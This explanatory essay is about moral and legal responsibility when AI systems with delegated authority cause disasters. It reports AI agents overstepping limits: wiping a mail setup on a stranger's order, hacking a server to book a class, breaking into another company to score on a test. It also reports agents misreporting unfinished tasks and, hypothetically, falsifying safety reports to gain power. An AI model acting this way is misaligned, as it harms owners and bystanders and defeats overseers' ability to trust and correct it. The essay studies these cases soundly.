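# Who is responsible when AI causes a catastrophe with authority people gave it

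## What responsibility requires and how a gap can open

Responsibility for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject in moral philosophy and law about who should take the blame, give an explanation or pay when an AI system does damage. It has become more pressing as companies, public agencies and armed forces let AI systems act without asking a person first. An AI agent, for example, pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines, so it can buy a train ticket where older software would only have listed the trains. Its power to do so is called granted authority because people or institutions gave it to the system, either by decision or by letting a practice grow.

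When such a system causes a disaster, blame might fall on the developer that trained or built it, the institution that deployed it and set what it may do, or the operator who supervised it or worked beside it. Some people would add the AI itself. Some philosophers think that in certain cases none of these qualifies. They call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame or an account seems due, though no person or organization meets the conditions for being responsible. Whether such a gap can occur depends on those conditions and on the kind of responsibility in question.

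### Cause, blame, answerability and liability

A woman is minding her neighbour's dog for an afternoon. She shuts the garden gate and checks the latch. A teenager who knows that the dog bites opens the gate as a joke, and the dog runs out and bites a postman. The dog caused the wound directly, and the teenager caused it indirectly. The teenager is also to blame, because he did something wrong and knew what he was doing. The woman did nothing wrong, but the dog was in her charge, so the postman can fairly ask her what happened and what she had done to prevent it. She is answerable, meaning that she owes him a reply. The owner was in another city, but is liable if the local law makes owners pay for bites however careful they were.

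The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates cause from blame with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She plainly caused it, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. Blame here makes resentment, censure or punishment a fitting response. Answerability is less demanding. As Kiener explains it in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, an answerable person owes others an explanation of her conduct, and whether she deserves blame depends on how good the explanation is. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to undergo punishment for it, and a legislature can impose it on people who are not morally at fault.

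In everyday speech, people also use "responsibility" for the duties that come with a position. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI law and ethics, calls this role responsibility and gives the example of a scientist who works with a tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she drops the tube, and the poison kills her colleagues, she has caused their deaths but is not to blame for them. Before the accident, her role responsibility was to check the glass for cracks and make sure the room was sealed.

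### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person must meet two conditions to deserve blame. One of these, the control condition, is that she acted freely, which on a standard reading means that she could have done something else. Harry Frankfurt disputed that reading in 1969. He imagined a man who acts for his own reasons while someone else stands ready to make him do the same thing if he wavers. The man has no alternative and still seems responsible. For harm done through machines, the most important question is the more practical one of whether the person could have stopped or redirected what happened. Kiener grants that people often control whether to use an AI system at all, but once they have decided to use it, the system may run too fast, or in too complicated a way, for anyone to step in. If the decision was justified, and neither negligent nor reckless, having taken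 a risk may not be enough to make anyone responsible for the bad outcome.

The knowledge condition concerns whether the person was aware of the right things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. It seems that John is to blame only if he knew what he was doing (he did not mistake the button for a light switch), knew why it was wrong and what it might lead to, and believed he had a permissible alternative.

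Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a result to be responsible for it. If his action breaks someone's arm, some require him to have foreseen a broken arm, while others require only that he foresaw that someone might get hurt. As usually worded, the condition covers what he could reasonably have foreseen, even if he did not foresee it. This matters for AI because a company that runs driverless cars knows that such cars sometimes hit people, but not which car will hit whom, or why. The company meets the condition if general foresight is enough, but Kiener thinks the condition will be very hard to meet if it requires something more specific.

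Ignorance does not always excuse. Suppose John mistook the button because he had thrown away, unread, the booklet that the fitness centre gave him when it hired him. Most philosophers would trace his blame back to throwing the booklet away. But Michael Zimmerman and others point out that if blame always requires awareness, John is to blame only if he knew at that moment that he was doing wrong and might end up ignorant of something important. People who cut corners seldom think this, so the requirement would excuse many of them. Critics respond with the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and gives the child the wrong food. The babysitter still seems to be to blame, even though the danger never occurred to her.

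Some theorists set both conditions aside and ask whether the harm reflects badly on anyone's character, judgement or regard for others. Kiener thinks AI poses a problem for this test too, because a driverless car can hit a pedestrian through bad luck.

### Matthias's argument about machines that learn

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines leave their makers without the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. On his account, an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because it sets out what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, since everybody knows how candles behave. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour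 as it works.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only for what she controls, and control takes knowledge of the relevant facts and a free choice among alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine loses this control. The machine's behaviour comes more and more from what it meets in use, and the maker can neither read off what it has learned nor predict what it will do.
3. The maker cannot remove the errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.
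4. The operator cannot make good the loss. The machine may have information that he lacks, or work too fast for him, or run where no expert is available.
5. Society will not give these machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the work.
6. There will therefore be more and more harms over which nobody had enough control to be justly responsible.

Matthias supports the claim about lost control with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction can explain and correct each one. With an expert system, which reasons from stored rules, she no longer follows the order of the steps but can still inspect the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so she has to test it from outside. Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) may continue after the machine enters service, which makes earlier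 tests out of date. In genetic programming, the machine writes the program. Finally, a system that moves around on its own may go wrong where its maker cannot see it.

His cases are modest. In one, an elevator that learns the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator will eventually settle into the best overall pattern, yet have had no way to predict this wait. In another, a program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. One could require a pathologist to check each result, but the program is meant to serve rural areas that have no senior pathologist.

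Matthias says that statistical knowledge does not help answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not rule out an error. He thereby takes the strict side in the dispute over how specific foresight must be, with little argument. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the elevator if it did not properly advertise the dangers, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the wait. His conclusion also requires that the machine be unfit for blame, which he assumes without argument.

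Makers cannot fully predict the machines Matthias describes, mainly because the machines keep learning while in use. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the argument to present-day AI agents, which can be unpredictable for other reasons. An agent may depart from its instructions because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses methods its developers and users did not intend. It may also follow text that an outsider has planted in its input, or make an error. Krook imagines an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal set by its user. Neither the developer nor the user could predict the crime, and the agent has no legal personality and, in law, no guilty mind. The agent might also have hired people through an online labour platform to carry out parts of the plan, and they might not have known what they were helping with.

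### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI does this for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI makes the decision.

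The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. More fundamentally, a system that learns and makes its own choices will sometimes do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

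Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of his day. A weapon that truly picks its own targets is a different matter for him, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and punishing the officer would mean punishing him for a decision he did not control. (A human operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control is what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.)

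Sparrow argues that the machine itself could be held responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The machine would have to suffer in a way that would make its punishers feel they had seriously wronged it if it later proved innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a moral person at risk. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever reach this point. For the foreseeable future, he expects them to resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not developed enough as moral agents to bear the blame.

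Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies must not use fully autonomous weapons. His premise about just war is that respect for an enemy requires that somebody can bear responsibility for killing him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A weapon can meet this requirement despite isolated accidents for which nobody is to blame, but not if it typically leaves nobody responsible. Sparrow accepts that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to push armies into dropping that safeguard.

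His argument depends on a threshold of autonomy that he does not specify. He argues that as autonomy grows, first the programmers and then the officer "at some point" stop being responsible. He does not say what this autonomy consists of, because philosophers have not settled that question for human beings either.

### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow were concerned mainly with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI also puts other forms of responsibility at risk, and for different reasons.

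Matthias described what they call a culpability gap. Their example is an avoidable crash of a partly automated car. The driver relied on the car, and its maker bought digital systems from another firm. That firm may have used machine learning from a third, with data from thousands of other drivers, and a public agency set the rules. Each of them may have a legitimate excuse, since none of them alone could reasonably have predicted or prevented the crash. If such excuses become routine, people have less reason to take care and victims are less likely to receive compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat.

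A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why, and it matters even if nobody has been harmed. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to explain it to her patient, because even the system's designers cannot fully trace how it distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones, and because companies keep their methods secret.

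Officials owe more formal explanations to a public forum that can question and judge them. A public accountability gap appears when an agency moves decisions from case workers, who met citizens in person, to programmers and data analysts. These people often work in private firms, and the public seldom sees what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who described contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

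The active responsibility gap arises when people who design or use AI do not see their duty to prevent future harm, or cannot act on it. One example is the manager of a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are none of her business. Another is a group of soldiers who know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* excludes such duties from the gap, on the ground that developers of autonomous systems plainly have them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could agree with that and still be worried, because a duty does not prevent harm if the person who has it fails to notice it or cannot carry it out.

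Separating the gaps also shows which of them a remedy would close. A law that made car makers pay for every crash would compensate the victims, but it would not give the doctor anything to tell her patient.

### The problem of many hands

A harm can have many contributors, as the car crash did, even when no AI is involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". He observed that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. A standard illustration is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, the ship was unstable to begin with, and the bulkheads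 on the car deck were not watertight.

A gap in responsibility can open even when only three people are involved. *Being implicated*, an article on guilt and indignation, describes a man trapped under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him call but walk on, and he dies. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but one alone could neither have lifted it nor fetched help. Each did wrong by ignoring him, yet no single person's failure explains his death.

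Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts that organisations can bear some responsibility but objects to blaming only the organisation, because that treats all its members as equally to blame or excuses them all. He prefers to describe the harm more narrowly. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil, perhaps no individual caused "the environmental damage", but identifiable people may well have neglected the usual precautions in drilling the well. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen what a particular crew would do, since some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent manager should expect them. Thompson still finds that the damage exceeds everything the individuals did wrong, added together.

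Scholars dispute whether that remainder is a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says it is not, because several people were to blame for the ferry disaster and the difficulty was finding out who they were and how much blame each deserved. In a true gap, nobody would be to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that bureaucracies and companies can produce culpability gaps without AI, and that AI makes these gaps more frequent by adding opaque systems.

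A catastrophe makes each of these difficulties worse. Its scale makes the harm more disproportionate to any one person's fault, and many people in several organisations have usually contributed to it. It is also irreversible, so compensation cannot restore what people lost. Matthias accepts machines that learn from their mistakes, but this assumes that society can recover from those mistakes.

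## Establishing what authority the AI was given

The first step in dividing responsibility for an AI disaster is to find out what authority the system had and who gave it, because different people can be responsible for the same act depending on whether someone had authorised it.

In an invented example, the grid case, a developer builds an AI agent to help run an electricity network. The agent issues switching commands, which open and close the breakers that route the current. It issued unsafe commands in the developer's tests, but the developer ships it anyway. The grid company that buys it turns on automatic execution, so commands take effect without waiting for a person. An operator in the control room still sees each command and has 20 seconds to approve it. One day the operator approves a command from the agent that blacks out a large region and causes $4 billion in losses. The command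 would have run even without the operator's approval.

An investigator who starts with the grant of authority would look into who at the grid company turned on automatic execution, when they did it, and whether they had seen the developer's test results. An investigator in a hurry would probably start later, with the operator, because his approval was the last human act before the blackout and is logged under his name.

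### Questions to ask and records to collect

An article on AIhub argues that explaining a failure by saying the system acted autonomously draws scrutiny away from human decisions, including where to set each limit on what the system may do. An investigator can find out what those decisions were by asking six questions.

| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| Which powers did the AI have? | Account permissions, tool lists and settings as they stood on the day; limits on intended use in the contract or manual |
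| Who gave it each power, and did they have the right to? | Change logs with names; the organisation's rules on who may approve such changes; minutes of meetings |
| When did each power begin, and which version of the system held it? | Version histories; time-stamped logs of settings and updates |
| What evidence did they have that this was safe? | Test reports, risk assessments, and whatever the developer sent to the buyer |
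| Who could take the power back, and how fast? | Shutdown procedures, staff rosters, records of drills and earlier suspensions |
| Who knew how the AI was behaving? | Incident reports, complaints from operators, alerts, messages about near misses |

Writers on medical AI have drawn up similar lists. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, neither a court nor an internal review can determine what caused a harm without knowing which version of the model ran and what it produced. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* would allow a system to be used only if documents name the party responsible at each stage, the party with authority to suspend use, and the points where one party hands over to another.

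Investigators can easily overlook the question about taking power back, because they tend to look for the moment when someone gave it. But a manager who can withdraw a power, knows of the warnings and leaves it in place is in much the same position as one who grants it again each day.

The answers can change what the facts mean. If the developer sent its test results to the grid company, whoever turned on automatic execution accepted a known danger. If the developer withheld them, the company granted the power without knowing the danger. Or a junior engineer who had the password but no authority to make the decision may have changed the setting. Whether the company granted the power then depends on whether anyone senior found out and left it on.

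In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, leaving a chain of decisions that no human can easily reconstruct. This is a serious obstacle to finding out what went wrong, but less of one to establishing what authority the AI was given, since somebody allowed the first agent to delegate work and a record of that permission may survive.

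### Within the grant, beyond it, or by seized power

Once the investigator knows what authority the AI was given, they can sort its harmful acts into three kinds. Some fall within that authority. Others exceed it but use means that came with it. The rest use power that the AI seized against the will or without the knowledge of those entitled to grant it.

The command that caused the blackout was within the grant, because the company had let the agent issue switching commands and had let them run automatically. It makes more sense to describe a grant by the types of action it covers and the conditions attached to them than by the results people hoped for. No institution authorises a disaster, so if a grant automatically excluded unsafe commands, no harmful act could ever fall within one. This command would have gone beyond the grant if the company's rules had forbidden any command that loaded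 a line above its rated limit, and this one had done so.

For a clearer case of the second kind, suppose the agent has a maintenance account so that it can read the settings of the relays that protect the network. The account also happens to allow changes, and the agent switches a relay off. Nobody authorised this, but the agent did it through an account that somebody had issued to it. If engineers had instead cut off the agent's access after a near miss, and it got back in with a password copied from their files, it would have seized that power.

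The sorting applies to single acts, and one catastrophe may include all three kinds. Sorting an act also does not settle who is to blame for it. The engineers in the last example had not authorised the agent's return, but they may have been careless with their passwords.

### An approval from the wrong person

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small but well-documented case of the second kind. The experimenters gave AI agents email accounts, permanent storage and unrestricted use of the command line on virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to trick or break them. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner.

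Natalie, a non-owner, asked one of the agents, Ash, to keep secret a made-up password she had emailed to it. Ash revealed that the secret existed, but not what it was. Natalie then asked it to delete the email, but it had no tool for doing so. She kept pressing, and Ash came up with alternatives, including a reset of the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved the reset, then approved it again when Ash checked with her. Ash wiped its mail setup, and its owner, Chris, had to reinstall it.

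The agent deleted the email setup on its own machine, which was less damage than Shapira and colleagues suggest when they write that it blew up its mail server. The mailbox at the email provider survived, and Chris could still see the message there that the agent reported deleting.

The reset is best treated as outside the authority Chris gave the agent, even though the agent used access he had given it. He had put no restrictions on its tools, so it was technically able to do anything with the machine, but he had not given strangers the right to order the destruction of his email setup. A log that recorded only a request, a warning and two approvals would make the reset look unusually well authorised, so the entry also has to include who approved it and whether that person had any right to.

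In another episode, a non-owner asked an agent to change a bank account number in some stored emails, arguing that its technical access gave it permission. The agent and the mail server shared storage, so the change was possible. He claimed that if security mattered, the two would have been on separate machines, so the agent must have been built this way to make such corrections. The agent declined and kept to the ordinary email interface. The argument also fails for people, since a cleaner's key to an office does not entitle him to read the files. The argument is more plausible if the owner has long known about the access, watched the agent use it and said nothing.

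The experiment also shows why an investigator cannot rely on what an AI agent reports or stores. Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and all of them could edit the files that held their own operating instructions. Evidence of what authority an agent was given should come from copies kept where the agent could not change them. The study gives no figures for how often such failures happen, because its purpose was to find out whether they could happen.

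### Power gained with consent

An AI can also gain power with the agreement of the people it will affect. Whether they lose anything depends on the kind of power, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without another losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich, and her patients become healthier. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Even this need not harm them, and Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

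He reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over someone. He stays mostly neutral about what makes such power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. The ability to do so may be enough, even if the holder never does. By that standard, a contract signed by the grid company, but not by the households that depend on the network, does not settle whether the agent's power is legitimate. It also matters whether the company can still correct the agent or switch it off.

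Philosophers worry that AI systems might seize power because power helps with almost any goal. Bales follows Joe Carlsmith in defining power as, roughly, anything, such as money or control of useful technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. If some AI systems choose their actions to promote a goal, many of them will therefore have a reason to seek power, whatever their goal is. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably. But he notes that those who take the danger seriously expect people to have already given AI systems a great deal of power, which would make it easier for the systems to take more. If they are right, investigators of a seizure will usually find that power people had already granted helped make it possible.

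Some power will be hard to classify as granted or seized, because an AI may get it without force, by paying people, trading with them or persuading them. Bales points out that changing someone's beliefs and preferences to suit one's own interests is itself a way of exercising power. This helps explain why consent obtained by deception is closer to seizure than to a grant. Consent matters because it leaves the decision with the person who gives it. Suppose the grid agent sends its managers false reports that every command has passed a safety check, and they give it control of a second region because of those reports. The managers signed the order, but they did not agree to give more control to an agent that had falsified its safety reports.

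The second region is closer to seizure but is not always seizure, because the managers may have had an easy way to check the reports and not bothered, or the false reports may have been mistakes. When Ash reported that the secret was gone, nothing suggested that it was seeking more power. Before calling the second region seized, an investigator would want to show that the agent gained its new power through the false reports and made them for that purpose. The records may be enough to show how it gained the power, but its purpose is much harder to prove.

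It also matters who did the deceiving. If the developer hid test results that the grid company needed to know about, the company's consent was defective from the start. Even then, the AI did not seize its authority, and the deception traces back to the people who decided to withhold the results.

### What agency law can and cannot do

Lawyers have long had to decide when one party's act counts as another's. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. (An agent in this sense is usually a person or a company, such as an estate agent.) A law-firm post on Mondaq, a website that carries legal commentary, expects American courts to apply the same categories to AI:

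- Express authority comes from explicit instructions. For an AI agent these include settings and permission switches, so automatic execution in the grid case is an example.
- Implied authority comes from the nature of the task or from past dealings. It might arise if a user has repeatedly let the AI do a certain kind of thing without stepping in.
- Apparent authority depends on outsiders. It exists if something the principal said or did leads them reasonably to believe that the agent has authority.
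- Ratification happens afterwards, when a principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an act it had not authorised. The law may then treat the act as authorised.

These categories are useful to investigators even outside court because each depends on different evidence. Express authority can be found in the settings, while implied authority requires reading months of logs to see what people tolerated. If a junior engineer turned on automatic execution without permission, his superiors ratified that decision if they found out, liked the savings and kept the setting.

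These categories suit deals better than disasters. Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent and rely on its appearance of authority, such as the customer of a Canadian airline whose chatbot gave false information about bereavement fares. A tribunal held the airline liable and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A family that loses power in a blackout hasn't relied on any such appearance. Ratification is also of little use for the act that caused the disaster, because nobody accepts benefits from a blackout, though it may apply to earlier acts of the same kind that turned out well.

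A deeper difficulty is that an AI agent is not a legal person. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent must consent to act for the principal, and it is unclear what would count as consent by software. When a human agent oversteps his authority, the victim can often sue him, but nobody can collect damages from an AI. *Law-Following AI* observes that the law regulates even companies and other artificial persons by regulating the humans through whom they act. If a company acts through software, there may be no human carrying out the act for the law to regulate.

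Courts can sometimes avoid the difficulty by treating a company as the agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used the software. It did not decide whether Workday was liable.

Weinstock and two colleagues at Harvard propose a different model, medieval English law on dogs and other animals. According to Harvard Magazine, they would classify AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. A system that controls vehicles or sorts emergency patients resembles a pit bull, which is dangerous but has an owner who can be held liable. This model doesn't require the agent's consent. But it does little to help an investigator establish what authority the AI was given, because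 a liable owner pays for the bite whether or not he authorised it.

### Authority that grew without a decision

Implied authority can build up slowly. In a version of the grid case where nobody ever turns on automatic execution, the operators at first spend several minutes checking each command. After the agent does well for a year, they check more quickly. The company notices that they seldom reject anything and cuts a shift. With fewer people watching, someone shortens the time for review, then shortens it again, and eventually the operators approve whatever appears. The agent is now running the network, although no meeting's minutes record a decision to let it.

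Writers on gradual disempowerment fear something similar on the scale of a whole society. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) are concerned with AI taking over decisions in government and the economy. They report that several theories suggest that, beyond some threshold, people may no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take those decisions back. They also note that no widely accepted way exists to measure how far this has gone. They propose a formal model based on social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

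Bales says that many AI systems with narrow goals might together deprive humans of influence over the direction of civilisation, even though none of them sought power. He largely sets this possibility aside to concentrate on systems that do seek power. Responsibility is probably harder to assign when no system seeks power, because there is neither a seizure of power nor a clear grant of it to investigate.

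Software can add to the drift. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied responded to a brief request in conversation by starting a background process with no end date, then reported success. The person who made the request had not agreed to a process that would run indefinitely.

A slow handover usually involves many small decisions, which an investigator can still identify. Somebody cut the shift, somebody shortened the review, and if an operator complained that he no longer had time to think, somebody read the complaint and did nothing. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* also argues that responsibility gaps come from how organisations structure delegation, not from complexity. This argument helps an investigator decide where to look. The paper's historical cases include Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and the Golem, which illustrate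 the argument but cannot establish it for a modern utility.

Silence should count as granting authority only when the person who kept silent knew what the system was doing and could have objected. This protects a new manager who inherits an arrangement she has had no chance to understand. It also makes dates important, because the power to object can shrink over time. If the grid company's staff who knew how to run the network by hand retired in the spring, a director who discovered the problem in the autumn had much less power to return to manual control than his predecessor, even though the company could still do so on paper. The decisions that matter most may be those made shortly before the last practical chance to go back.

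### Hilbert's five layers

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), an article in PNAS, describes where in the making and use of an AI system the people behind such decisions could be. Martin Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, who has given expert testimony in litigation over AI and social media algorithms. He argues that every machine learning system begins with a goal that a human chose, and that people make further choices at each later stage. He divides the process into layers numbered 0 to 4.

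| Layer | Human choices | In the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developers choose what training will optimise | What the developer rewarded the agent for |
| 1. Training and alignment | The developer selects data, design and feedback | How it trained the agent, and what it did about the unsafe commands in its tests |
| 2. Deployment | The provider or deployer sets the use, the audience and the safeguards | Automatic execution and the 20-second window |
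| 3. Use | Users give instructions | The tasks that staff set for the agent |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators watch for failure and correct it | The operator's review of each command |

At each layer, Hilbert asks how specifically the person intended the result. He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Like a manufacturer of fair dice, the model's developer does not choose any particular result, but it does choose the process that makes some outputs likelier than others. Its responsibility depends on what it knew, or should have known, about the dangerous ones. On this view, the grid developer can be responsible without having foreseen the command that caused the blackout, because it had seen unsafe commands in its tests. Matthias would have required more, because he thought statistical knowledge was not enough for responsibility.

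Hilbert thinks that an AI's actions trace back to human choices even when it seizes power. He cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into another company, Hugging Face, to score better on a test. People had disabled the agent's safety controls and made the score its goal. He says an AI's actions would stop tracing back to human choices only if it could replace its own goals with ones that did not derive from any human input, which no existing system can do.

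His map is most useful as a checklist of people to interview. It discourages an investigator from stopping at the operator in Layer 4, and it puts the most important part of the grant, the choice of powers and safeguards, in Layer 2. It is much weaker as proof that someone is always to blame, because almost any event involving a machine traces back to a human choice if one goes far enough. Whoever first decided to train a model to predict the next word contributed to everything the model later did, but did not authorise any of it by making that decision. Knowing which goal the developer chose at Layer 0 also does not tell us which goal the system learned.

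Applying the layers also requires distinguishing owners from non-owners. In Ash's case, Natalie belongs in Layer 3 because she gave the instructions, and Chris belongs in Layer 2 because he set up the agent and left its tools unrestricted. Hilbert allows responsibility to shift towards a user who gets around reasonable safeguards, but Natalie had almost none to get around. She only had to ask, because the agent could not reliably tell whether she was entitled to an answer.

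## Deciding whether the AI itself can be blamed

Hilbert's layers contain only people, but in the grid case the agent, not a person, composed the command that caused the blackout. Many readers will think a finding incomplete if it gives the agent no blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier experiments in which people readily blamed machines. In one, participants assigned roughly similar blame to a human, a group and a robot run by AI. In another, participants read accounts based on publicised AI failures. When an account described a moral violation, they judged the AI's actions to be more wrong, but not the actions of the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

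These experiments measure how people react. But an investigator needs to know whether the AI deserves the blame, because blaming it may reduce the blame placed on a person who deserves it more.

### What something must be like to deserve blame

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) holds that an entity must have moral agency, knowledge and control to be fit for blame. It has moral agency if it can judge its choices right or wrong and respond to those judgements. A dog pursues goals but lacks moral agency, because it cannot judge whether it ought to pursue them.

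*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds the condition that blame must be able to affect its target, physically or mentally. The condition is proposed as necessary but not sufficient, since dogs feel pain but nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Sparrow sets a stronger condition, that a machine must be able to suffer to be punishable. List has no such condition, and it is open to doubt because people blame a bomber who dies in his own explosion, although no penalty can affect him. A defender could reply that censure might have affected him while he was planning the attack.

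### How current AI agents measure up

Present-day agents respond to reasons, at least in their behaviour, but not reliably. In the experiment with Ash, one agent rejected a stranger's argument for changing a bank account number, but Ash gave in to another stranger and wiped its mail setup. Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour reflects moral agency. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), some hold that a system with a sufficiently complex functional organisation could be a moral agent. Others hold that current systems lack consciousness or moral understanding, or that they act in accordance with reasons without acting *for* them. An investigator cannot settle this disagreement from a log, because both sides can accept every entry in it.

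The same goes for understanding that something is wrong. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency, gives the example of an assistant told to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data was down for maintenance, so the assistant hacked it and leaked other people's personal information. In its reasoning trail, the text it produced while working out what to do, the assistant called this a big step that it would normally check with her, then noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

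That note would be close to a confession if a human assistant had written it. Coming from an AI, it is evidence that the system represented the relevant consideration and acted against it, but people still dispute whether anything understood the consideration. The investigator can use the note without settling that dispute, because it suggests that the developer trained a system that can identify a serious step and take it anyway to get a place in a class.

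Censure has the least effect. Reprimanding an agent may change what it does for the rest of a conversation. But Nathan DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a language model often carries nothing over from one call to the next unless developers build a memory around it. Engineers can retrain the model or switch it off, but it has no career to lose and no fear of prison.

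### The case that machines cannot deserve blame

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that a responsible agent must be the author of its acts and able to commit itself to them. Today's language models are transformers, which generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next token (a word or part of a word). The paper concludes that a system built this way lacks the agency that responsibility requires, even if it can reason or handle images and speech.

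This argument moves too quickly from how a system works to what it can be. A description of a human brain as cells passing signals would not mention commitments either. List thinks agency can exist in biological, electronic or social "hardware", so for him the question is whether the whole system meets the conditions.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is more cautious. It calls blaming today's machines absurd, because nothing anyone says or does can hurt them, but it leaves open whether future machines could be blamed. A robot's cry after falling down the stairs does not show that it is in pain. But if a scientist replaced a person's nerve cells over a month with microchips that did exactly the same job, it would be harder to dismiss the idea that something made of chips could feel pain.

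### The comparison with companies

List's best argument for the opposite view starts from companies. Economists and political scientists have to treat firms and states as agents with beliefs and goals to explain what they do. List argues that if we need a property to explain something's behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. The inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise* found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the law held nobody adequately responsible. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility.

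List applies the same reasoning to AI systems above some threshold of autonomy and, like Sparrow, compares their designers to the parents of grown children. He does not infer that an AI is responsible merely because somebody ought to be. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which few people are to blame, but that does not make the hurricane responsible.

Companies pass List's test because they can have procedures for deciding what is permissible, such as ethics committees, and because outsiders can challenge them with moral reasons and get a reasoned answer. List wrote in 2021 that existing AI systems did not yet meet the conditions, though he saw no barrier in principle. Today's chatbots look much closer to passing because they can give a moral justification for almost anything they do. But a justification is relevant only if the judgement it expresses also guides the system's conduct.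 An investigator has reason to check whether it does, because some of the agents in the experiment with Ash reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

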